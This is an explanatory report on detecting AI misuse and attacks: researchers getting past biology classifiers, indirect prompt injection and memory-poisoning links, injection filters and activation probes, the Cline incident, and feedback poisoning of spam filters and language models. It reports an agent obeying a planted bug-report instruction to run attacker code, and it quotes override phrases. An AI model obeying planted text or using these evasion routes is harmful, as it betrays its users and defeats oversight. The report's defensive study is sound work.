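In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers limited the quality of the help, which Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical.

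In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. But knowing which gene helps a virus evade the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and Claude helped with both largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these researchers were experts designing new molecules. One project aimed to find painkillers and other medicines, but some molecules in its collection act on targets linked to paralysis. In the other, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. This could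 have been concealment or ordinary caution about unpublished work.

Lowering the classifier's threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because a classifier given only the request can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher who asks the same thing. Similarly, a query monitor can't distinguish students from distillers who send the same questions. Anthropic concludes that it needs evidence about accounts and institutions to verify who its users are, and stored data to detect misuse. It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has approved.

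### Privacy and access

Storing conversations would affect many people who are not under suspicion. The platform in the chikungunya case hid its users' requests behind a service that keeps no data, which explains why Anthropic wants records. But a hospital or a drug company may choose such a service to protect patients or unpublished results, and ETSI advises chatbot operators to avoid keeping full prompts. A provider could reduce the intrusion by storing only the conversations that its classifiers flag, but this would have preserved little from the two toxin cases, which the classifiers mostly let through.

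Scientists may also object to what a provider does with the records. Anthropic notes in its report that researchers accidentally disclose secrets of defensive value, and suggests that such insights could inform policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. It shared its findings in the chikungunya case with government authorities. Details of scientists' confidential work could therefore reach a foreign government even when nobody has accused those scientists of intending harm.

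Checks on institutions can exclude legitimate researchers. Someone at a small or little-known laboratory may have trouble proving that a project is legitimate, and someone in an unsupported country may have no way to apply. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for. Hiding one's location is weak evidence of a plan to build a weapon, since people also do it to use Claude for ordinary work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company chose to block doubtful research without waiting for certainty. This caution also hinders some medical work.

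Institutional checks can also approve the wrong people. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of scientists employed to develop biological weapons believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could pass an interview about intent without lying. An affiliation can also make harmless work look suspect. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking everyone at those institutions would have stopped mainly harmless work, so an affiliation is a better reason to review a project than to refuse it.

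## Instructions planted in web pages and documents for AI agents

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is trying to misuse the model. The usual target is an AI *agent*, a language model that can take actions such as opening web pages, sending emails or running programs.

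Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about baking bread. The page's author has added an instruction, in white type on a white background, for AI systems to drop their task and tell a story about a tiger. People can't see the instruction, but the agent reads it and may return a story instead of a summary. The model receives the request and the page as one text and can't reliably distinguish the user's sentences from the page's. If the agent can also pay bills, an attacker could plant an instruction to make a payment.

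The planted text is the attacker's preparation, and it sits on a website, in an inbox or in a shared file rather than in the agent's query log. Once an agent reads it, the text is also a sign of effect.

### Searching the web for planted text

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for instructions planted for AI agents in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", which returned mostly research papers and security articles that quoted such instructions. It then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the results.

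Most of the genuine cases were pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, self-promotion, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few were attempts to obtain private data or delete the user's files, but Google thought most of these were experiments or jokes. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

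In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They got 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them (43%) as instructions to AI systems. The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows the number of instructions for each purpose. Some had several purposes, so the counts add up to more than the total.

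| Purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal a secret |

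Site owners had themselves placed about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl, often to discourage companies from copying their pages. Whether these count as attacks depends on whether one takes the site owner's view or the user's. A site owner may regard an instruction to output random numbers as self-defence, but a user whose agent obeys it doesn't get the summary they asked for.

Some planted text is meant to steal money. Zscaler, a security company, found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Forcepoint, another security company, found complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.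 Forcepoint also found text on many sites that may have been a test of which AI systems would obey. If such a test makes an agent contact the attacker's server, the agent's operator could find that contact in its network log.

Planted text can stay online long enough to give a scanner months of warning. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of pages where they had found planted instructions. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained such instructions. But lists of these pages go out of date. By January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the pages' HTML elements had disappeared. The search also missed pages behind logins, instructions with unfamiliar wording, and sites that show planted text only to AI agents.

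Injections with unfamiliar wording may be the largest of these gaps. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in roughly 1% of about 200,000 real CVs. More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction, so a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would have missed most of them.

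Planted text is also about 1,200 times as common in the CVs as in web pages. Suppose a detector catches 80% of planted text and falsely flags 1% of harmless documents. About 45% of its alarms on the CVs would be right, but on web pages it would raise about 1,550 false alarms for each correct one.

The intent behind a planted instruction can be hard to establish even after someone finds it. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes research papers with hidden requests for favourable reviews. One author defended the requests as traps for reviewers who secretly used AI. Zhicheng Lin, who studied 18 such manuscripts, rejected this defence because setting a trap does not require asking for praise.

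### Links that change an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

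Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and free tools for making such buttons were available online. The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft reports that their success varied between assistants and over time.

A company's security team has time to act because the link is visible in an email before anyone clicks it. Microsoft published a search for emails that contain a link to an AI assistant along with words such as "remember" or "trusted". Another search lists the employees who clicked. Even after a click, the team may prevent harm, because the user can delete the stored memory before asking for a recommendation that it would distort.

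Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate for these searches. They would also flag a colleague's harmless link that prompts the assistant to remember that the team reports in euros. A filter that checks only the pages and files an agent retrieves would miss the attack, because the planted text arrives as if the user had typed it.

### Filters that read the retrieved text

An operator can screen each text an agent retrieves before the model acts on it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 such filters in two simulated settings, AgentDojo (banking, travel and office work) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu carried out the correct steps for each task without a language model and recorded what every tool returned, which gave a set of harmless results. Liu then planted instructions, repeated the steps and labelled the changed results hostile. A third test used BIPIA, an older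 collection of emails, tables and code.

The table shows six of the filters. The detection rates are for thresholds that falsely flag 1% of harmless texts in the same test. In the last two columns, each filter runs at its default threshold, and a task counts as stopped if the filter flags any text the agent needs.

| Filter | Year | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, τ-bench |
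|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 2026 | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2025 | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |

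One of PIGuard's false alarms was a message confirming a password change. If the operator drops flagged text or halts the agent, the user's task fails even though there was no attack. PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of harmless AgentDojo tasks this way. Horizon-Labs would have stopped none, but the test had only 97 tasks, so its true rate could be as high as 3%.

False alarms from a filter stop longer tasks more often, because the agent retrieves more texts. AgentDojo tasks need an average of 3.5 retrieved texts. If a filter falsely flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, it would stop about 3% of these tasks, and it would stop an agent that reads 50 pages to plan a holiday 39% of the time.

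Training data explains much of the difference between the tests. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, the collection on which it did best. It also included most of the attack phrases that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. This didn't help PIGuard detect them inside a tool's results, where it caught 52% of the phrases from its training data and 56% of the others. An operator therefore learns little from a filter's published score and should test the filter on the content the operator's own agent reads.

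The filters did worst on requests for a harmless but unrelated task, such as the tiger story. PIGuard caught 93% of these in BIPIA, but none of the other methods shown caught more than 39%. All the attacks came from public collections, and an attacker who tried different wordings against a filter would probably evade it more often.

### Comparing the model before and after it reads

A filter has to distinguish instructions to the agent from the instructions to people that are common in ordinary documents. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) instead examines how the text changes the model's activations. It defines *task drift* as any departure from the user's task, whether or not the new task is harmful.

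Their method records the activations at the last token twice, once when the model has read only the user's request and again when it has also read the retrieved text:

drift = activations after reading − activations before reading

If the page is an ordinary one about bread, the model's task is still to write a summary, so the difference should resemble the one for other harmless pages. If the page also contains a request for a tiger story, the difference should change in a recognisable way. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the two.

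Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless planted tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious instructions and jailbreaks. It reached an AUC of at least 0.99 on six models. On a harder private collection, with longer documents and subtler wording, it scored 0.93, and retraining raised this to 0.99. These scores don't show how many attacks the classifier would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

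The drift was about equally large whether or not the model carried out the planted task. An alarm therefore means that the model has registered a new instruction, which it may not follow. The drift also grew as the model processed more of the planted text, so an operator might eventually be able to remove one passage instead of dropping the whole page.

Other detectors use only the model's activations after it reads the text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that such probes can score well for reasons other than the planted text. Researchers usually train them to distinguish the moment just after an agent reads planted text from other moments in the same attacked conversation, but these moments also differ in position and text length. Kale and Vishwanath reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 using seven simple counts,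 such as the step number and the length of the text, without using the model.

To correct this, they added harmless examples that matched the attacks. Some came from the same point in the same task, without the planted text, and others contained a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table shows how often the same kind of classifier raised a false alarm when trained on each set of data. The figures are medians for six models at the default threshold, in applications that appeared in the training data.

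| Harmless text | Usual training data | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no planted text | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 95% | 11% |
| Instruction to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop | 81% | 33% |

These rates are far too high for a detector that stops tasks, but Kale and Vishwanath intend the probe, like Anthropic's jailbreak probe, only as a first filter before a slower check. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal texts in the training applications, it caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and 82% in unfamiliar applications. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a million harmless texts would trigger 10,000 unnecessary checks. At one second each, these would take less than three hours of computing, and users would lose a task only if the second check was also wrong.

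Which detector catches more attacks can depend on the traffic used to set the thresholds. In unfamiliar applications, with thresholds set on the new application's own traffic, a simple filter based on word frequencies caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe caught 74%. With thresholds from the training applications, the filter caught 38% and the probe 82%. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who tried to disguise their effect on the activations.

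### Checking the action against the request

An operator can also check whether an action the agent proposes serves the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of a page about bread, sending an email doesn't obviously serve that request, however the attacker worded the planted text. The check has to happen before the agent acts, because a sent email can't be recalled.

This check can miss attacks and raise false alarms. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and planted text changes the account number, the check can miss the change because the agent still proposes to pay a bill. If a user asks an agent to sort out a trip, cancelling a hotel could be what the user wants or what planted text told the agent to do. The operator can ask the user to confirm, so that a false alarm delays the task by a few seconds instead of stopping it, but users who see too many such questions will approve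 them without reading. The check also misses attacks that change only the answer, such as a biased recommendation or an undeserved high score for a job applicant.

Liu tested a related idea by giving two general language models the user's request and a retrieved text, and asking whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of attacks in the two agent settings, fewer than the best filters caught. The models checked the retrieved text, not a proposed action, so the result doesn't show how well action checks work.

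An operator can't rely on the agent to report the problem either. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages with planted instructions, the models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six runs, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway. Models obeyed more often, in 3.9% of runs, when they received only the page's plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a line was hidden, and a detector could also have used that formatting.

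### How a bug report led to an unauthorised software release

In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up an agent based on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of the attack that followed, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attacker's actions from public records.

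| Date (2026) | Event | Where the evidence was | Days before the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reports the flaw | Cline's security reports | 47 |
| 2 January | Khan tests the flaw on a public copy of the project | Public GitHub records | 46 |
| 28 January | An unknown person files a bug report with planted instructions | Cline's list of bug reports | 20 |
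| 28 January | The agent probably reads the report and obeys | The agent's run log | 20 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes | Khan's blog | 8 |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's software | The public software registry | 0 |

The agent's run log isn't public, so the time at which it acted is an inference. The attacker closed the report about five minutes after filing it and changed its title, which had contained the planted text, to "user error". Someone reading the list the next day would have seen nothing suspicious. The report was later deleted, but after the unauthorised release Bargury recovered the original title from a public archive of GitHub activity.

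According to Bargury, the agent ran the attacker's code, which led to the theft of a credential for publishing Cline's software. Either a filter or an action check might have stopped this. But the planted title presented the extra command as a step needed to sort the report, so a check that accepted this explanation might have let the command through.

The same account opened and closed more test reports until 31 January, and a search for repeated odd reports might have caught them. Khan's tests had been visible for more than three weeks by then, and Bargury thinks the attacker copied them. A scanner that found those tests would have flagged a researcher with no hostile intent, but it would also have pointed to a real flaw.

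Cline had the clearest warning of all. Khan reported the problem to it directly 47 days before the unauthorised release, but Cline didn't act until Khan went public. It then tried to cancel its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one, so the stolen credential still worked eight days later. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It contained no malicious code but installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Rizwan doesn't say who noticed the unauthorised version.

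Cline no longer uses AI to sort bug reports. It says any future automation of this kind will be able to read, but not to run commands. Planted text could still make such an agent misjudge a bug report, but not run a program.

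## False feedback to a spam filter, and slow shifts in a model's decisions

False feedback can change the model itself, whereas planted text misleads an agent during one task. Many operators retrain their models on user reports, so an error introduced by false reports can affect everyone who uses the new version. A Google spokesperson told The Daily Dot that Gmail relies on machine learning powered by user feedback, which helps it adapt quickly when spammers change tactics. Anyone who clicks "Report spam" or "Not spam" supplies a label that may help train the next filter.

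Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts or reports were involved, or whether any attempt let more spam through. *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail*, by Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti, states that by 2016 Gmail had over 900 million users and handled hundreds of billions of messages a week. Changing how the filter treats all mail would therefore take an enormous number of false reports, but changing how it treats one kind of message could take far fewer.

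### Outvoting the honest users

Suppose a simple filter blocks messages with a certain phrase as long as more than 90% of the reports about them are "spam". Honest users have filed 10,000 reports, 9,500 (95%) of them "spam". A spammer then sends copies to accounts they control and marks each one "not spam". After 556 false reports, the share of "spam" reports falls to 9,500 / 10,556, just under 90%, and the next version of the filter lets the phrase through. Real filters weigh many features, but false reports can mislead them in a similar way about messages that few honest users have reported.

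The false reports are a sign of preparation, and the extra spam that the retrained filter lets through is a sign of effect. If the operator retrains the filter every Sunday and notices the reports on Wednesday, it has four days to remove them.

A burst of reports is more suspicious if the accounts behind it seem related, for example because they were all opened on the same day and have marked mail from only one sender as not spam. But harmless bursts also occur. When a shop moves to a new mail server, the filter may start sending its receipts to the spam folder, and thousands of customers may mark them as not spam on the same day. An operator that ignored every burst would discard the reports that could correct this mistake.

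Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or network address can contribute to the training data, for instance by giving less weight to each additional report from the same source. If 20 accounts file the 556 false reports, each files about 28. Suppose the operator counts an account's first report fully, the second as a half, the third as a quarter, and so on. Each account then contributes less than two full reports, so the 20 accounts together contribute less than 40, and the "spam" share stays at 94.6%. The spammer would need about 280 accounts to get the phrase past the filter. The operator doesn't have to identify the hostile accounts, but this method also discounts reports from honest users who report a lot of spam.

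Another common defence is to discard training examples that look unusual, but this may not work against a coordinated campaign because its reports resemble each other. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) studies a related attack on AI systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants several differently worded passages that all support the same false claim. These passages form a dense cluster rather than appearing as outliers, and their agreement can make the claim look more reliable.

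Attackers can also use feedback to get legitimate content blocked. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. A more focused attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein warns operators against penalising anyone on feedback alone and against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback arranged it. Google had often seen attackers promote other people's legitimate content to hide their own activity or to get innocent users punished.

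### Comparing recent decisions with earlier ones

An operator that misses the false reports may still notice a change in the filter's output. Operators usually compare scores from a recent window of traffic with scores from an earlier reference window. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* does this by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The invented figures below are for a filter that gives each message a spam score from 0 to 1.

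| Score | Messages at or below it, reference window | Messages at or below it, recent window | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 52% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 63% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 72% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 76% | 6 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If no other score has a larger gap, the test statistic is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. With 1,000 messages in each window, chance alone would produce a gap above 7.3 points only about 1% of the time, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm. The gap would have to exceed 23 points with 100 messages per window, but only 0.23 points with a million, and ordinary changes in people's mail could easily cause a gap that small.

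*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting such shifts in image classifiers. The best method overall ran this test on the probability the classifier gives each label and raised an alarm if any gap was large enough, after correcting for the number of tests. Operators can therefore use the model they already run as a detector. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms per comparison, the method detected 52% of shifts from 50 images when half the images were affected. When only a tenth were affected, it detected 24% from 50 images and 66% from 10,000.

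At such a threshold, an operator who ran the test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year, even if the traffic never changed. Rabanser and colleagues also say they don't offer their method as a defence against a worst-case attacker, who could change the inputs without changing the outputs being compared.

### When the change is harmless

Some real shifts do no damage. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has a training part and a test part, which researchers usually treat as random samples of the same data. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear difference between the two parts, but it didn't harm the classifier. The sixes in the training part lean slightly to the right, while those in the test part are more open and centred.

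Email traffic changes for many harmless reasons. A product launch can bring many announcements, a news event can bring appeals for donations, and shops send more advertising before Christmas. The attempts to manipulate Gmail's filter came in the same season. Calibration on past traffic doesn't fully solve the problem of telling harmless changes from attacks, as Khilar's tests on chat traffic showed.

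The operator can find out whether the mail or the filter has changed by running both versions of the filter on stored mail from both periods. Suppose the share of messages blocked is as follows:

| Filter | November mail | December mail |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 36% |
| Retrained version | 37% | 33% |

The operator's dashboard would show the share of mail blocked falling from 40% in November to 33% in December. The old version of the filter would have blocked 36% in December, so four points of the fall come from a change in the mail and the other three come from retraining. This doesn't show that anyone poisoned the feedback, since honest users may have taught the filter to stop blocking their receipts.

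Knowing which messages were really spam would help, but many people never report spam, and others open their mail days later. To reduce the number of labels needed, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish recent examples from reference examples, then checked the true labels of those it was most confident were recent. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This method needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the full sample. For 100,000 messages, that would be 100 to 1,000 labels, which is feasible but requires someone to read private mail.

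### Fifty decisions in a million

A spammer may want to get only a few messages through, such as false invoices to one company. Suppose a filter handles a million messages a day and normally blocks 400,000. If poisoning makes it deliver 50 messages it would otherwise have blocked, the share it blocks falls from 40% to 39.995%.

Even if nothing about the mail changed, the number blocked each day would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 490. The difference between two days would have a standard deviation of about 690. A test comparing the two days at a 1% false-alarm rate would need a difference of almost 1,800 decisions to raise an alarm, about 36 times as many as the attack changed.

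Breaking the traffic down by sender can reveal the change. If the filter blocked all 50 messages from one sender yesterday and delivered all 50 today, chance is practically ruled out. But an operator checking 100,000 senders with a false alarm rate of 1% per sender would get 1,000 false alarms a day, so it needs a much stricter threshold, which small attacks can escape. If the filter blocked all five messages from a sender yesterday and delivered all five today, the probability of that split by chance alone is 1 in 252. A threshold loose enough to catch it could raise about 400 false alarms a day.

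Bursztein suggests another comparison, a "dark launch", in which the retrained filter runs on live traffic alongside the old one without affecting anyone's mail. Both filters classify the same messages, so daily variation in traffic doesn't affect the comparison, and the 50 changed decisions appear as 50 disagreements. Ordinary retraining also changes decisions. If it changed one in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 other disagreements, but 50 in the same direction about one sender would be easy to find.

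### A trusted test set

Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset", a collection of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify correctly before launch. Because the messages are fixed and already labeled, a change in email traffic over a holiday can't cause a false alarm, and the operator doesn't have to wait for users' reports. A failure doesn't prove an attack, since a programming mistake or poorly chosen training data could also cause it. The collection needs updating as spam changes, and the updates must not come from the feedback it is meant to check.

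The main weakness of a test set is that it can miss the messages an attacker targets. If the operator drew its test set of 10,000 messages at random from the million in the earlier example, there would be about a 60% chance that it contained none of the 50 the attacker cared about.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, show that a general test can fail to reveal that a language model has been poisoned. Their simulated attacker has only an ordinary user's access and can't write the model's answers, so the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood whenever it appears. The researchers trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 2,000 pieces of feedback, a tenth of them poisoned. The model then chose the false claim 65% of the time in multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, up from 5%. Its score on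 a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%.

In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones made the model choose the falsehood 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so a large volume of honest feedback offered limited protection. The effect was weaker when the model wrote its own answers, only 16% of which contained the false claim even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure code appeared more often, in 60% of the programs the model wrote after training on 2,000 pieces of feedback. The tests used open models, and a commercial provider may filter feedback in ways the researchers couldn't test.

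Test sets should therefore include small categories that an attacker might target. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of the data used to retrain a jailbreak classifier made it block every harmless multiple-choice question in a test, although it had blocked almost none before. If one prompt in 1,000 were a multiple-choice question, this would raise the overall share of blocked prompts by only 0.1 percentage points, but an operator that scored those questions separately would see that the classifier blocked all of them.

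### Teaching a detector that an attack is normal

Many anomaly detectors also retrain automatically because normal traffic changes over time. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) shows how an attacker can exploit this in a detector for backbone networks, the main links that carry internet traffic between cities. The attacker wants to overwhelm a target with a flood of traffic without being detected.

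The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic, such as the daily rise and fall. It subtracts these patterns from new traffic and raises an alarm if too much is left over. Each week, it relearns the patterns from the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged.

The attacker prepares by sending junk traffic along the route of the planned flood. This makes traffic on that route vary more, so PCA treats the variation as one of the normal patterns. When the flood comes, the detector subtracts most of it as normal.

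| Preparation | Traffic used in the test | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Real | 3.67% |
| 10% more traffic for one week, attacker sees one link | Real | 28% |
| 10% more traffic for one week, attacker knows all present and future traffic | Real | 38% |
| Traffic grows 5% a week for three weeks | Simulated | 50% |
| Traffic grows 15% a week for three weeks | Simulated | Over 70% |

With only one week to prepare, an attacker had to increase traffic suddenly by about 18% to get half the floods through. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks produces nearly the same increase, 16%, in steps that are harder to notice. When growth was slow, the detector removed only about 5% of the junk traffic from its training data each week. The researchers named this the "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly warming.

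As the poisoning in the one-week tests increased, the false-alarm rate fell along with the detection rate. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might therefore think the detector was improving. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that tracking more patterns doesn't protect the detector.

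Their defence, also called Antidote, replaces PCA with a version that is less affected by extreme values. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the most variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean. If five deviations are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average square is 3.8. If an attacker raises the last deviation to 30, the average square rises to 182, but the median deviation is still 2. Antidote replaces variance with a measure based on medians. It also uses an alarm threshold better suited to the traffic left over after subtraction.

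On clean data, Antidote worked nearly as well as the ordinary detector. After one week of poisoning, it missed about half as many floods as the ordinary detector. When traffic grew by 2% a week for ten weeks, it missed fewer than 20%, compared with more than 50% for the ordinary one. Faster growth worked at first, but the attack became less effective as Antidote detected more of the junk traffic and removed it from the training data.

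The researchers simulated the traffic for the multi-week tests because real traffic changed so much that the ordinary detector often did badly from one week to the next, even without an attack. The simulated traffic had no such drift, so these tests don't show how well Antidote would distinguish slow poisoning from slow growth in harmless traffic.

An operator can also compare each week with a much older one. A check that allows changes of up to 10% from week to week never raises an alarm at growth of 5% a week, but a comparison with three weeks earlier shows a 16% rise. This method also raises more false alarms, as the old, trusted sample did in Khilar's tests.

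Some researchers try to limit the damage instead of detecting the attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) seeks mathematical guarantees for models that keep learning while an attacker adapts to them. One of its tests is on a model that learns from people's ratings how helpful a chatbot's answers are.

### Discounting reports or restoring the old model

When an alarm flags reports as possibly false, the operator can give them less weight before training the filter on them. The operator can do this on weak evidence, because an honest user whose report counts for less still receives mail as usual. But if the operator discounts too many honest reports, the filter will be slower to learn about new spam and correct its mistakes.

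An alarm about the filter's decisions comes after training. If the retrained filter is still in a dark launch or failing its trusted test, the operator can keep the old one running while investigating. No extra spam reaches users, so the effect signal has a positive lead time. A false alarm makes users wait longer for a better filter, which matters most when a new kind of spam is spreading.

The operator can restore an earlier version of a filter that is already in service, but can't undo the harm to someone who has already paid a false invoice. The operator also has to choose which version to restore. After three weeks of slow poisoning, last week's filter is probably affected too. Going back three weeks avoids this but discards what the filter has learned from honest reports since then, so spam it had learned to block gets through again.

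Restoring the old filter doesn't remove the false reports from the training data, so the next retraining could cause the same problem. The operator needs a record of which account sent each report and which versions of the filter were trained on it. The operator can then remove the suspect reports and retrain on the rest, including the honest reports from those three weeks.
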